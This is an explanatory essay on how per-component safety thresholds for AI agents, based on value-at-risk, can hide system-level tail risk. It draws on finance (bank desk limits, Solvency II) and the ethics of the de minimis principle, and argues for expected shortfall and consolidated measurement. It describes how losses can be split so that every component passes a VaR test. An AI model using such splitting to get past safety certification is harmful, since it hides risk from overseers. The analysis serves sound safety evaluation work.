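# Does splitting tasks across many AI components hide tail risk?

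## What do safety thresholds for components and for whole systems measure?

AI developers increasingly build systems out of many parts. A model that searches documents may pass its findings to another that writes code, or thousands of copies of one model may work on a problem together. Safety testing also mostly covers one part at a time. According to *Emergence World* (2026), which describes a platform for long-running experiments with groups of AI agents, current certification evaluates each model in isolation and uses the result to license deployment. Every part of a system might pass its test while the whole system carries a larger risk of catastrophe than anyone would have approved. Banks had the same problem when they set risk limits for individual trading desks, and most of the concepts below come from work on that problem.

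Here, a component is one model, agent or tool-using step that somebody tests or approves separately within a larger AI system. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running code or moving money, as well as producing text. Components that work in sequence, each taking the output of the one before, form a pipeline. In an example from *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025), one agent fetches a country's literacy rates from UNESCO or the World Bank, and a second writes the script that plots them.

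An agent swarm is many AI agents working at once on a shared task or in a shared environment. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that a swarm had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* put the effort at roughly 10,000 agents working for about 88 hours. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents worked in groups and could message others in their own group. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once, and the agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. All of them ran on the same internal model, which OpenAI replaced partway through with a further-trained version. OpenAI also used its coding tool, Codex, to combine the most useful insights from different groups and pass them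 on. The shared model and the messages both matter for safety because either one can cause parts of a system to fail together.

### Loss and its tail

System loss is the total harm that the whole system does in one run or one period. Nobody knows it in advance, so the theory treats it as a random quantity, written $L$ here. Losses are positive, so a larger $L$ is worse. The unit might be dollars, leaked records or injured patients, and choosing one requires judgment. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, avoid choosing a single unit by keeping harm as a list of separate quantities that the deployer picks. Most of the argument below needs only a single number.

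How component losses combine into a system loss depends on the kind of harm. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, add up safety losses over the successive steps of an agent's work. Shabadi and Alur take the largest single loss. In one of their cases, a drone crosses a series of rooms with a different controller in each, and the loss depends on the closest it comes to an obstacle anywhere on the route. When losses cannot be negative, their sum is always at least as large as the largest one, so adding is the more cautious rule.

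The tail of a loss consists of its rare, very large values, and tail risk means both how probable those values are and how large. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent pays invoices for a company. On 980 of 1,000 runs it does no harm. On 15 it pays somebody twice and loses 1,000 dollars, and on the other 5 it sends 100,000 dollars to a fraudster. The average loss is 515 dollars a run, which seems minor. Pan and colleagues object to averages because a severe loss with a small probability $\varepsilon$ adds only about $\varepsilon$ times its size to the average, and that product can be small even when the loss is enormous.

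Value-at-risk (VaR) is the level that the loss stays at or below with a stated probability, such as 99%. For a confidence level $c$,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_c(L)=\inf\{q:\Pr(L\le q)\ge c\},$$

the smallest number $q$ for which the loss is at most $q$ with probability at least $c$. The invoice agent's loss is zero with probability 98%, which falls short of 99%, and at most 1,000 dollars with probability 99.5%, which is enough. Its 99% VaR is therefore 1,000 dollars. (Some authors, Shabadi and Alur among them, label the same figure by the remaining tail probability, here 1%.)

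That calculation didn't use the 100,000 dollars, so the 99% VaR would still be 1,000 dollars if the fraudster had taken 10 million. VaR doesn't account for how severe the damage is once it occurs, which *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) counts as one of VaR's deficiencies.

Expected shortfall (ES) repairs that. It is the average loss in the worst cases beyond the confidence level, for instance the worst 1%, and it also goes by the name conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR:

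$$\mathrm{ES}_c(L)=\frac{1}{1-c}\int_c^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du.$$

The formula averages the VaR over every confidence level from $c$ up to 1. The invoice agent's worst 1%, or ten runs in 1,000, are the five frauds and five of the fifteen double payments. Its 99% ES is therefore $(5\times 100{,}000+5\times 1{,}000)/10$, or 50,500 dollars.

The formula counts only five of the fifteen double payments, while a common shortcut averages all losses at or above the VaR. The two methods agree when losses spread smoothly over a range, but here the shortcut would include all twenty harmful runs and give 25,750 dollars, about half the right figure. Agent losses may well be lumpy in this way, with most runs harmless and a few very costly, so the formula that Acerbi and Tasche set out is the better choice. They also show that its result changes gradually as the confidence level changes, whereas VaR can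 jump. The invoice agent's VaR is 1,000 dollars at 99.5% and 100,000 at 99.6%.

### Three kinds of component threshold

A component threshold is a limit on measured risk that each component must meet separately. The simplest kind limits the probability of failure. Testers define failure and require that it happen on at most, say, one run in 1,000. A VaR limit caps the component's VaR at a stated confidence level, and an ES limit caps its ES in the same way.

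A limit on failure probability turns out to be a VaR limit in other words. Take the rule "harm above level $h$ has probability at most $e$". It requires $\Pr(L>h)\le e$, which is the same as $\Pr(L\le h)\ge 1-e$. So $h$ belongs to the set of numbers from which the definition of VaR picks the smallest, and the VaR at confidence level $1-e$ cannot be above $h$. The argument also runs backwards. The loss stays at or below its own VaR with probability at least $1-e$, and if $h$ is no smaller than the VaR, the loss stays at or below $h$ with at least that probability too. Hence

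$$\Pr(L>h)\le e \iff \mathrm{VaR}_{1-e}(L)\le h.$$

For the invoice agent, "a loss above 5,000 dollars on at most 1% of runs" and "a 99% VaR of at most 5,000 dollars" are the same rule, and the agent meets it. The equivalence also holds for failures that have no size, such as obeying an instruction that an attacker has planted in a web page. If the loss is 1 when the failure happens and 0 when it does not, a failure probability of at most $e$ means a VaR of zero at confidence level $1-e$. Any weakness of VaR is therefore also a weakness of probability limits.

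An ES limit is stricter than a VaR limit of the same size because ES is never below VaR at the same confidence level. A component that meets an ES limit of 5,000 dollars therefore also meets a VaR limit of 5,000 dollars, but a component can meet the VaR limit and still exceed the ES limit, as the invoice agent shows. The figures below are for that agent, with the fraud at its original size and then a hundred times larger.

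| Figure for the invoice agent | Fraud costs 100,000 dollars | Fraud costs 10 million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a loss above 5,000 dollars | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 99% VaR | 1,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |
| 99% ES | 50,500 dollars | 5,000,500 dollars |
| Average loss | 515 dollars | 50,015 dollars |

### Failing separately and failing together

Each of these figures describes a single component. How several components behave together also depends on how their failures are related. Failures are independent when knowing that one component has failed doesn't change the odds that the others have. Losses are comonotone when they always rise and fall together, so that one component's worst runs are also the worst runs for all the others. This is the strongest form of positive dependence. In a common-cause failure, several components fail because of one shared cause, such as a flaw in the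 model they all run on.

Independence and comonotonicity describe patterns in the losses, whereas a common cause is a mechanism that usually produces a pattern between the two. Suppose two agents each fail on 1% of runs. If they are independent, both fail on 0.01% of runs. If they are comonotone, both fail on 1%, because neither ever fails without the other. If a flaw in a shared base model makes both fail on 0.2% of runs and their other failures are independent, both fail on about 0.21% of runs. That is about 20 times the rate for independent agents, even though roughly four-fifths of each agent's failures are unrelated to the shared flaw. Testing either agent alone would show a 1% failure rate in all three cases.

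Nagaraj and Lee treat the shared foundation model as the standard example of a common cause. If a whole fleet runs on one model, a bad update reaches every agent at once, whereas a fault stays local if each agent runs its own. Agents that defer to one another more heavily under stress can also start to fail together, even if they share no model. The monograph's numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real deployment, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often they do.

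### The trading-desk problem

If a bank gives each trading desk its own risk limit and every desk keeps to it, the bank's total risk will not exceed the sum of the limits if its risk measure is subadditive. This means that the risk of a sum of losses never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. Föllmer and Schied, in *Convex and coherent risk measures*, identify this as the property that lets a firm decentralise risk management by setting a limit for each desk.

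Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, trace the theory to *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), by Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath. The four proposed properties that a measure of risk should have, four in all and including subadditivity, and called measures with all of them "coherent". They also examined the methods then in use, including quantile-based methods such as value at risk (VaR). In the abstract of a talk also titled *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Heath concluded that VaR, then the main tool for measuring risk, gives a firm no sound way to divide a risk limit among its activities.

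AI components present the same problem as the bank's desks, but the bank's remedy does not carry over as easily. Banks hold capital against losses, and a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss. Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing offsets the harm an AI agent does in this way, because some of it is irreversible and no later payment can make up for it. If they are right, a system whose total risk is too high must itself be changed, and it matters more to estimate the total correctly beforehand.

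### How risk hides

Here, splitting a task hides risk when every component passes its threshold but the whole system breaches the limit that its operator or regulator would set for it. Let $L_1,\dots,L_n$ be the component losses, $b_1,\dots,b_n$ their thresholds, $L$ the system loss, $B$ the limit for the whole system and $\rho$ the chosen measure of risk. Risk is hidden when $\rho(L_i)\le b_i$ for every component but $\rho(L)>B$. The definition assumes that the component figures are correct, with no cheating or faulty tests. It compares the system with a limit rather than with a single large model doing the same job, so a divided system can hide risk and still be safer than the undivided one. The definition uses "would set" because often nobody has written $B$ down.

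A system can exceed its safety threshold while every component meets its own, most simply because nobody adds up the component risks. For example, 10,000 agents might each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster during a run, the most their individual thresholds permit. If the agents fail independently, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is just under 1%. That is nearly ten times the limit for an operator who would accept one chance in 1,000 for the whole run. Pan and colleagues make the same criticism of guardrails that check an agent's steps one by one. Their own method gives the whole workflow a single risk budget, so a risky early step leaves less of it for later steps.

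Sometimes the operator does add up the components' risk figures, but figures such as VaR can't soundly be added. Suppose two independent agents each have a 0.8% chance of losing 1 million dollars and otherwise cause no harm. Each agent's 99% VaR is zero, because 0.8% is less than 1%, so the operator's total is also zero. But the chance that at least one of them loses the money is about 1.6%, so the 99% VaR of the pair is 1 million dollars.

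Even a sound risk measure, correctly added, fails if the system's loss exceeds the sum of the component losses found in separate tests. Subadditivity limits the risk of that sum, but not harm that arises only when the components interact. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden capability alone, can reach it by combining what they have. The smallest case needs only three capabilities, one of which requires the other two at once. For example, an agent that can read customer records and another that can send mail outside the company could together leak the records. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs pairs of agents that are each safe on every input when run alone but unsafe when run together, where "unsafe" means that an agent at some point calls a dangerous program. Each agent in such a pair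 shows zero loss when tested alone, so the component risks add up to zero under both VaR and ES. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that failures of this kind often take time to emerge and spread, so question-and-answer tests will generally miss them. It recommends assembling all the agents as they will run in deployment and watching them over many rounds in a controlled environment.

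## How can every component pass when the whole system should fail?

Suppose a system has 100 components, each with a 0.9% chance of failing on any run. Each failure causes a loss of 1, and the system's loss is the total. The tester requires each component to have a 99% VaR of zero, meaning no loss on at least 99% of runs. All of them pass, because each causes no loss on 99.1% of runs. If the operator sets the same limit for the whole system, whether the system meets it depends on how often components fail on the same runs, which the component tests don't measure.

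If the failures are independent, the chance that a run has none is $0.991^{100}$, or about 40.5%, so at least one component fails on about 59.5% of runs. Three or fewer components fail on 98.7% of runs, and four or fewer fail on 99.8%, so the system's 99% VaR is 4.

Suppose a system has 100 components, each of which fails on 0.9% of runs and loses 1 when it fails. If no two components ever fail on the same run, one fails on 90% of runs, and the system's 99% value at risk (VaR) is 1, which is also its largest possible loss. If all the components fail together, the system loses 100 on 0.9% of runs and nothing on the others, so its 99% VaR is zero and it passes.

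*VaR at Its Extremes* (2025) points out that the worst-case VaR is generally higher than the VaR when failures always occur together. For example, suppose a shared fault occurs on 1.011% of runs and makes 89 of the 100 components, picked at random, fail. Each component still fails on only 0.9% of runs, because the fault misses it 11 times in 100. Every component therefore passes, but the system's 99% VaR is 89. No pattern of failures can raise it to 90. The average is 0.9 failures per run whatever the pattern, so 90 or more components can fail on at most 1% of runs, which a 99% VaR excludes.

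| How the failures are related | Runs with some loss | Largest possible loss | System's 99% VaR | System's 99.5% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 59.5% | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| Never coincide | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 89 at a time | 1.01% | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| All together | 0.9% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The components' 99% VaRs sum to zero in every row, but the system's VaR is above zero in three rows, so VaR is not subadditive. This violation disappears at 99.5%, where each component has a VaR of 1 and no row's system VaR exceeds their sum of 100. Components that fail slightly less often than their threshold permits are the ones to worry about. Developers may well produce many of these, since they have little reason to keep improving a component once it passes.

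If the components always fail together, the system's VaR is zero, the same as the sum of the components' VaRs, yet the system loses everything about once in 111 runs. Splitting does not cause this, because an undivided system with a 0.9% chance of losing 100 would pass the same test, even though its 99% ES would be 90.

### What a set of passes guarantees

A 99% VaR limit leaves each component 1% of runs on which it may do any amount of harm, and different components may do their harm on different runs. Let $q_i$ be the VaR of component $i$ at confidence level $1-e_i$, so that its loss exceeds $q_i$ with probability at most $e_i$. The sum of the losses can exceed $q_1+\dots+q_n$ only if at least one component exceeds its own $q_i$, and the chance of that is at most $e_1+\dots+e_n$. Hence

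$$\mathrm{VaR}_{1-(e_1+\dots+e_n)}(L_1+\dots+L_n)\;\le\;\mathrm{VaR}_{1-e_1}(L_1)+\dots+\mathrm{VaR}_{1-e_n}(L_n).$$

Embrechts, Liu and Wang (2017), in *Quantile-based Risk Sharing*, derive this as a special case of a wider inequality. VaR is therefore subadditive in a sense, but the tail probabilities add up along with the losses. If 20 components each stay within a limit on 99% of runs, the system's total loss stays within the sum of those limits on at least 80% of runs. With 100 components, the guarantee covers 0% of runs.

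The component figures alone can't give a tighter bound. The tail probabilities of the hundred components above sum to 90%, so the formula guarantees only a 10% chance of a harmless run, and the chance is exactly 10% if the failures never coincide. To guarantee a 99% chance for 100 components without knowing how their failures are related, the tester would have to hold each component to 99.99%.

### Splitting a loss to fit the threshold

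So far the components were given and the pattern of failures was a matter of luck. Somebody who controls the division can do much better, or much worse from the regulator's point of view. Wang (2016), in *Theory and Practice of Risk Measurement*, gives a short construction. Take any positive loss $X$ and a confidence level $p$. Divide everything that could happen into $n$ separate events $A_1,\dots,A_n$, each with a probability below $1-p$, which is possible whenever $n>1/(1-p)$. Then let part $i$ carry the whole loss if $A_i$ happens and nothing otherwise:

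$$X_i = X\cdot \mathbf 1_{A_i}.$$

The parts add up to $X$, because exactly one of the events occurs. Each part has no loss with probability above $p$, so its VaR is zero. At the 99% level, 101 parts are enough. Even a system that lost a million dollars on every run could be split this way, with each part responsible for the loss on about 0.99% of runs.

With fewer parts the splitter can't hide everything, and Embrechts and colleagues work out how much remains visible. For a loss $L$ and parts with tail probabilities $e_1,\dots,e_n$ that sum to less than 1, the lowest total of VaRs that any division can reach is

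$$\mathrm{VaR}_{1-(e_1+\dots+e_n)}(L).$$

The inequality in the last section sets a minimum for the total VaR of the parts. A division reaches that minimum by ranking the possible outcomes from worst to best and assigning the losses in that order. The first part gets the losses in the worst outcomes, up to a total probability of $e_1$, the second gets those in the next $e_2$, and so on. The last part gets all the remaining losses, including a share $e_n$ that doesn't count toward its own VaR. Under this division, twenty parts with 99% limits are together only as strict as one 80% limit on the whole system. A system that did harm on 15% of runs could pass with a total VaR of zero, however large the harm was.

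Galichon (2010), in *The VaR at risk*, had earlier applied the idea to a holding company whose subsidiaries must each set aside capital equal to their VaR. The company divides the possible total losses into bands, each narrow enough that the loss is unlikely to fall in it, and makes a different subsidiary pay for each band. No subsidiary then needs any capital. If a single amount of loss is too likely for this to work, the parent company picks a subsidiary at random to pay all of it. Galichon left open what happens when the number of subsidiaries is limited, which the later theorem answers, and suggested that a regulator might charge firms a complexity penalty that rises with the number of subsidiaries.

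AI systems can also assign work at random. Suppose a router, which decides which agent gets each job, picks one of 101 identical agents at random, and every job ends in a loss. Each agent does harm on fewer than 1% of the system's runs, so an auditor who counted losses per run of the system would pass all 101. But a tester who gave one agent a series of jobs would see it fail every time. Counting losses per use of a component therefore detects the problem under random assignment, but not when every component works on every run and each does harm on a different, rare set of runs.

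### Insurers under Solvency II

Weber (2017), in *Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet*, applies the argument to the European Union's framework for insurers. Solvency II requires enough capital to prevent ruin over a year with probability 99.5%, which is a VaR limit. An insurance business can split into legally separate companies and move losses between them by contract. Weber proves that with enough companies, the total capital requirement falls to the amount the business would need if its best possible outcome were certain. At a tail probability of 0.5% each, 200 companies are enough. The result holds for every risk measure that, like VaR, disregards the far tail.

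Weber discusses one safeguard, a consolidated account. The supervisor adds up the gains and losses of all the companies in each scenario, so that transfers between them cancel out, and applies the risk measure once to the total. Solvency II essentially requires this for corporate groups, but Weber sees two ways around it. First, a business could build a network that doesn't legally count as a group, with some of its owners and companies outside Europe. VaR gives it a reason to do so, whereas under a coherent measure the separate requirements add up to at least the group's, so firms would want to consolidate. Second, even under worldwide consolidation, a group could move losses into one subsidiary and, because of limited liability, let it go bankrupt at the expense of outsiders. Weber therefore wants consolidation to come with joint liability for the whole group. Because consolidation can't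 remove the problem completely, Weber recommends replacing VaR in capital rules with a coherent measure such as ES, or with one from the broader class of convex measures, which also reward diversification. The contracts in the proof can move any loss anywhere, and Weber leaves it to future research to build them from assets that firms can actually trade.

For an AI system, the equivalent of a consolidated account is a record of the components' total loss on each run, from which a single VaR is calculated. For the hundred components, this would give VaRs of 4, 1 and 89. Consolidation corrects the error from splitting, but the VaR would still be zero when all the components fail together, because VaR does not measure the size of rare losses. The boundary problem also remains, because if a system uses agents that other companies run, its operator may have no record of the harm they do.

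### Deliberate and accidental splitting

Wang, Galichon and Weber all describe somebody who rearranges a fixed loss so that less of it shows. Most AI developers presumably divide tasks for other reasons, such as cost or speed, and dividing a task changes the loss itself. But the result can be nearly the same. If twenty independent components each do harm on 1% of runs, the system does harm on 18.2% of runs. A designer who made sure that no two components failed on the same run would raise this to 20%. The two figures are close because independent failures rarely coincide when the summed probability is small. The gap widens with more components, to 59.5% against 90% in the main example.

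Someone who splits risk deliberately can control how severe the hidden outcomes are. The division that Embrechts and colleagues describe puts the very worst outcomes into the shares that VaR does not count, which an accidental division does not tend to do.

Incentives can also produce this outcome without anyone planning it. Embrechts and colleagues model a market where firms trade risks and each tries to lower only its own measured risk. Under their assumptions, the division of risk that minimises the total measured risk is also a market equilibrium. If the chance of any loss is no greater than the sum of the tail probabilities that the firms' VaRs ignore, the price of handing a loss to another firm falls to zero, because taking on the loss doesn't raise any firm's VaR. AI developers don't trade losses this way, but a team that kept reorganising its pipeline until every component passed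 would be selecting for designs that spread harm thinly, even if nobody noticed.

But deliberate splitting is fragile. For losses that vary smoothly, Embrechts and colleagues prove that once any part is under a VaR limit, no optimal division is robust to small errors in the estimated loss distribution. A part that carries the losses from exactly 1% of outcomes has a 99% VaR of zero. If the true figure is 1.01%, its VaR jumps to the size of those losses. When harm is confined to a small share of runs, a cautious splitter could use extra parts to leave a margin for error. If harm occurs on 10% of runs, 20 parts could carry 0.5% each.

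Embrechts and colleagues conclude that a regulator who relies on VaR must restrict how far a firm can fragment itself. That makes sense when the firm is trying to lower its capital requirement. A similar rule for AI would also forbid useful divisions, and it would miss a system whose designers had good reasons for every component. Measuring the total loss works whether a system was split to lower a requirement or for good reasons.

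### When losses have very heavy tails

Because the hundred components were independent, a loss anywhere near 100 was extremely unlikely. Independence gives no such protection when losses have heavy enough tails. *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2026) studies losses for which the VaR of the sum is at least the sum of the VaRs at every confidence level between 0 and 100%. Raising the confidence level fixed the problem in the main example, but it doesn't help with these losses.

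Their leading example is the Pareto distribution, in which a loss exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-a}$ for every $x\ge 1$. The smaller the exponent $a$, the heavier the tail. When $a\le 1$, the mean is infinite because the probability of a large loss falls too slowly as its size grows.

The case of two components with $a=1$ is simple enough to work out directly. If their losses are comonotone, the two are always equal, and the total exceeds $t$ with probability $2/t$ for $t\geq 2$. If they are independent, an integration gives

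$$\Pr(X_1+X_2>t)=\frac{2}{t}+\frac{2\ln(t-1)}{t^2}.$$

The second term is positive for every $t$ above 2, so the independent pair is more likely than the comonotone pair to exceed any such $t$. The comonotone pair's VaR is the sum of the separate VaRs, so the independent pair's VaR is above that sum at every confidence level. It is about 5.1 at 50%, compared with a sum of 4, and about 205 at 99%, compared with 200.

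This follows from the exponent $a$. Two independent components have roughly twice one component's chance of a huge total, since one huge loss is enough. Two comonotone components have a huge loss no more often than one does, but it is twice as large, which multiplies the chance of exceeding a given level by $2^a$. When $a$ is below 1, $2^a$ is less than 2, so the independent pair is worse. When $a$ is above 1, the comonotone pair is worse far out in the tail. Chen and colleagues extend the result to independent components with different exponents, as long as none is above 1. They also show that spreading such a risk over several components is never better than concentrating it on the least risky one, for VaR and a wide class of other measures.

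VaR can't be superadditive at every confidence level for independent losses that have finite means and actually vary. ES is the average of VaR over all higher confidence levels, so if VaR were superadditive at every level, ES would be too. But ES is subadditive, so the ES of the sum would have to equal the sum of the ESs at every level. Chen and colleagues show that this requires the losses to be comonotone, which independent losses that vary can't be.

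Every real system has a maximum loss and hence a finite mean, but the result changes little if that maximum is very high. If each loss in the two-component example is capped at 1 million, the probabilities of all totals below 1 million stay the same, so the VaR of the pair still exceeds the sum of the individual VaRs at every confidence level up to about 99.9998%. Testers are unlikely to set a higher threshold. Whether AI losses have tails this heavy is an empirical question. *VaR at Its Extremes* names operational risk, catastrophe insurance and liability insurance as fields where infinite-mean models arise, and some harms from AI agents would fall into those categories. If the mean is infinite, ES is infinite too and can't be used to rank components.

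### Is it ever right to ignore a small risk?

Philosophers have found a similar problem with the *de minimis* principle, which holds that one may ignore a risk if it is small enough, for example if its probability is below one in a million. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that what the principle recommends depends on how one divides the risk. Suppose that 1,000 towns each ignore any chance below 1% of a death in the town, and that a new chemical gives each town an independent 0.9% chance of one. Every town ignores the chemical, but the chance of at least one death across all the towns is 99.99%, and the expected number of deaths is nine.

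Lundgren and Stefánsson turn this into a dilemma. If people apply the cut-off locally, they end up treating a nearly certain death as negligible. If they apply it globally, they must consider the risk to everyone it affects, over the long run and combined with any other risks people add later. Nobody can do that calculation, and the main reason for using a cut-off was to avoid such calculations.

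Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, allows that a person may reasonably disregard a one-in-a-million chance of causing a single death, but adds that most people would not say the same of a nuclear engineer whose work carries that chance of killing a million. Each of the million potential victims faces only a one-in-a-million risk. This is the ethical version of the case in which all the components fail together. The probability stays below the cut-off however one divides the risk, and the cut-off does not depend on the number of deaths.

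Lundgren and Stefánsson also raise an objection that doesn't depend on division. In their example, two playground paints are alike except that one carries a tiny risk of cancer. Someone who ignores tiny risks must rate the paints as equally good, although the safer one is never worse and sometimes better. Pass-or-fail thresholds have the same flaw. A component that never fails and one that fails on 0.9% of runs both pass, so the test gives a developer no reason to prefer the first, even though a hundred of the second kind together do harm on most runs.

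The principle has defenders. In *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, Aven and Seif (2022) observe that risk analysts commonly use it, and that debate about it has relied largely on probabilities, with less attention to uncertainty in a broader sense. They call the principle a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) quote this description in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* before clarifying their own argument.

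Martin Smith offers a more radical defence in *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025). He starts with the example that most people would drive to a pharmacy for a friend's headache pills, although the drive might kill somebody, and ignoring that risk looks right. Smith accepts that ignorable risks can destabilise decision theory and proposes to define them by how abnormal an outcome is instead of how improbable. That could stop the verdict from depending on how the risk is divided. If "at least one of these failures happens" is only as abnormal as the most normal failure on the list, then a collection of ignorable risks is itself ignorable. But if each failure in the hundred-component system were abnormal enough to ignore, the operator could also ignore the fact that something goes wrong on 59.5% of runs. Lundgren and Stefánsson raise the playground objection against this version too in *Can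 the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, and Smith replies to them and outlines possible modifications in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

The best defence of component thresholds is probably Lundgren and Stefánsson's own distinction between ignoring a risk and accepting it. A patient who accepts a serious risk of side effects because a medicine works well has still considered that risk. A tester could likewise judge a 0.9% failure rate acceptable given what the component does. But someone who accepts a risk still has to count it when deciding whether to accept another. If each certificate records the 0.9%, an operator can add up a hundred of them and see that the system might do harm on as many as 90% of runs. The operator can't do this if the certificates record only a pass or a VaR of zero.

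## Which risk measures can safely be added up across components?

Risk figures for components can safely be added up if the total never understates the risk of the whole system. VaR totals can understate it, because each component's harm can fall in the small share of runs that VaR leaves out. Expected shortfall (ES) is safe to add up, as is every other coherent measure, meaning one that satisfies the four axioms below.

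### The four axioms of coherence

Let $X$ and $Y$ be two losses and $\rho$ a risk measure. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, 2013) lists four axioms for a coherent risk measure: monotonicity, translation invariance, homogeneity and subadditivity, which means that $\rho(X+Y) \le \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$.

Monotonicity means that if $X\le Y$ on every run, then $\rho(X)\le\rho(Y)$. A component that never does more harm than another can't get a worse figure. The standard deviation violates this because it is zero for an agent that leaks 100 records on every run but positive for an agent that occasionally leaks one record.

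Translation invariance means that $\rho(X+m)=\rho(X)+m$ for any fixed amount $m$. If a component does an extra 10 dollars of damage on every run, its risk goes up by 10 dollars. For an AI system, where no capital offsets the harm, the axiom mostly ensures that risk and loss are measured in the same unit.

Under homogeneity, $\rho(hX)=h\,\rho(X)$ for every $h\ge 0$. If a payment agent moves to accounts ten times as large and fails just as often, its measured risk is ten times as high.

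Subadditivity is the condition $\rho(X+Y)\le\rho(X)+\rho(Y)$. It must hold however the two losses are related, so it is useful to someone who has tested the components only one at a time. VaR satisfies the other three coherence axioms but fails this one. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, wanted the four axioms to define what counts as a measure of risk at all. They called speaking of non-coherent measures of risk "useless and dangerous" and compared it to speaking of non-coherent measures of temperature.

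### Why expected shortfall is subadditive

Suppose testers run two components side by side 1,000 times and record both losses each time. The 99% ES of a loss is then the average of its ten largest values. Take the ten runs with the largest combined loss. On those runs, the first component can't have lost more in total than it did on its own ten worst runs, and neither can the second. So the combined loss over the ten runs is at most the sum of the two separate worst-ten totals. Dividing by ten gives

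$$\mathrm{ES}_c(X+Y)\le \mathrm{ES}_c(X)+\mathrm{ES}_c(Y).$$

The two sides are equal if the same ten runs are the worst for both components, as they are when the losses are comonotone.

Embrechts and Wang (2015), in *Seven Proofs for the Subadditivity of Expected Shortfall*, extend this counting argument to other losses by approximation. They also give a direct proof, which starts from the formula

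$$\mathrm{ES}_c(X)=\min_t\left\{t+\frac{\mathbb E[(X-t)^+]}{1-c}\right\}.$$

Here $(X-t)^+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds $t$, or zero if it doesn't, and the minimum is reached when $t$ is the VaR. Write $s$ for the VaR of $X$ and $t$ for the VaR of $Y$. The excess of $X+Y$ over $s+t$ is never larger than the two separate excesses added together, so

$$\mathrm{ES}_c(X)+\mathrm{ES}_c(Y)\;\ge\; s+t+\frac{\mathbb E[(X+Y-s-t)^+]}{1-c}\;\ge\;\mathrm{ES}_c(X+Y).$$

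The last step holds because $s+t$ is one of the values over which the formula takes the minimum.

The proof depends on the exact definition of ES. Acerbi and Tasche warn that the common shortcut, averaging all losses at or above the VaR, is not subadditive in general. It fails for the hundred components that each lose 1 on 0.9% of runs, if their failures are independent. Each component has a 99% VaR of zero, so the shortcut averages over all runs and gives 0.009, which adds up to 0.9 across the hundred. For the whole system, the VaR is 4 and the shortcut gives about 4.2, which is more than the sum.

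### What the sum guarantees

Suppose the system loss is never more than the component losses added together, so that $L\le L_1+\dots+L_n$ on every run. Monotonicity gives the first inequality below and subadditivity the second:

$$\mathrm{ES}_c(L)\;\le\;\mathrm{ES}_c(L_1+\dots+L_n)\;\le\;\mathrm{ES}_c(L_1)+\dots+\mathrm{ES}_c(L_n).$$

The same two steps work for any coherent measure. The condition holds if the system loss is the sum of the component losses, or if it is the largest of them, as with the drone crossing a series of rooms. It fails if the components together do harm that none of them does alone. Each $L_i$ must also be the loss that the component causes in the deployed system, which may differ from its loss in a separate test.

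For each of the hundred components, the worst 1% of runs consists of the 0.9% on which it fails and another 0.1% on which it does no harm, so its 99% ES is 0.9. The hundred figures add up to 90. The table compares that total with the system's actual figures for the four failure patterns considered earlier.

| How the failures are related | System's 99% VaR | System's 99% ES |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 4.3 |
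| Never coincide | 1 | 1 |
| 89 at a time | 89 | 89 |
| All together | 0 | 90 |
| Sum of the component figures | 0 | 90 |

If all the components fail together, the system's ES is exactly 90, so the component figures alone can't justify a bound below 90. If they fail independently, that bound is about 21 times too high. An operator with a system limit of 10 who looked only at the sum would then reject a system that meets the limit. To use the lower figure, the operator would need evidence about how the failures are related.

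The guarantee applies to the sum, which grows with the number of components. If a regulator allows every component a 99% ES of 1, a system of 100 components may have an ES of 100, and a swarm of 10,000 may have an ES of 10,000. Component limits guarantee a limit for the whole system only if they add up to no more than that limit. Dividing a system limit of 1 equally among 10,000 agents gives each agent a limit of 0.0001. If an agent loses 1 when it fails and nothing otherwise, and fails on at most 1% of runs, its 99% ES is 100 times its failure probability. Each agent could therefore fail at most once in a million runs, which would take a great many tests to confirm.

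An operator who has measured the whole system can divide its ES less crudely, by assigning each component its average loss on the system's worst 1% of runs. These shares add up to the system's ES. Tsanakas (2009), in *To split or not to split*, shows that under a coherent measure no share exceeds the component's risk measured alone. If the hundred components fail independently, each one's share is about 0.043, compared with a standalone ES of 0.9.

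### Worst cases over probability models

Under a mild continuity condition, a measure is coherent exactly when it can be written as

$$\rho(X)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\mathbb E_Q[X].$$

Each $Q$ is a model that assigns its own probabilities to the possible runs, and $\mathbb E_Q[X]$ is the average loss under that model. The measure is the highest of these averages over some fixed set $\mathcal Q$ of models. *Inf-convolution and optimal risk sharing with countable sets of risk measures* (Righi and Moresco, 2020) gives the theorem and the sets for several common measures. For 99% ES, the set contains every model that makes no event more than 100 times as likely as it really is. A failure with a real probability of 0.9% can therefore have a probability of up to 90% under a model in the set, so the ES for a loss of 1 is again 0.9.

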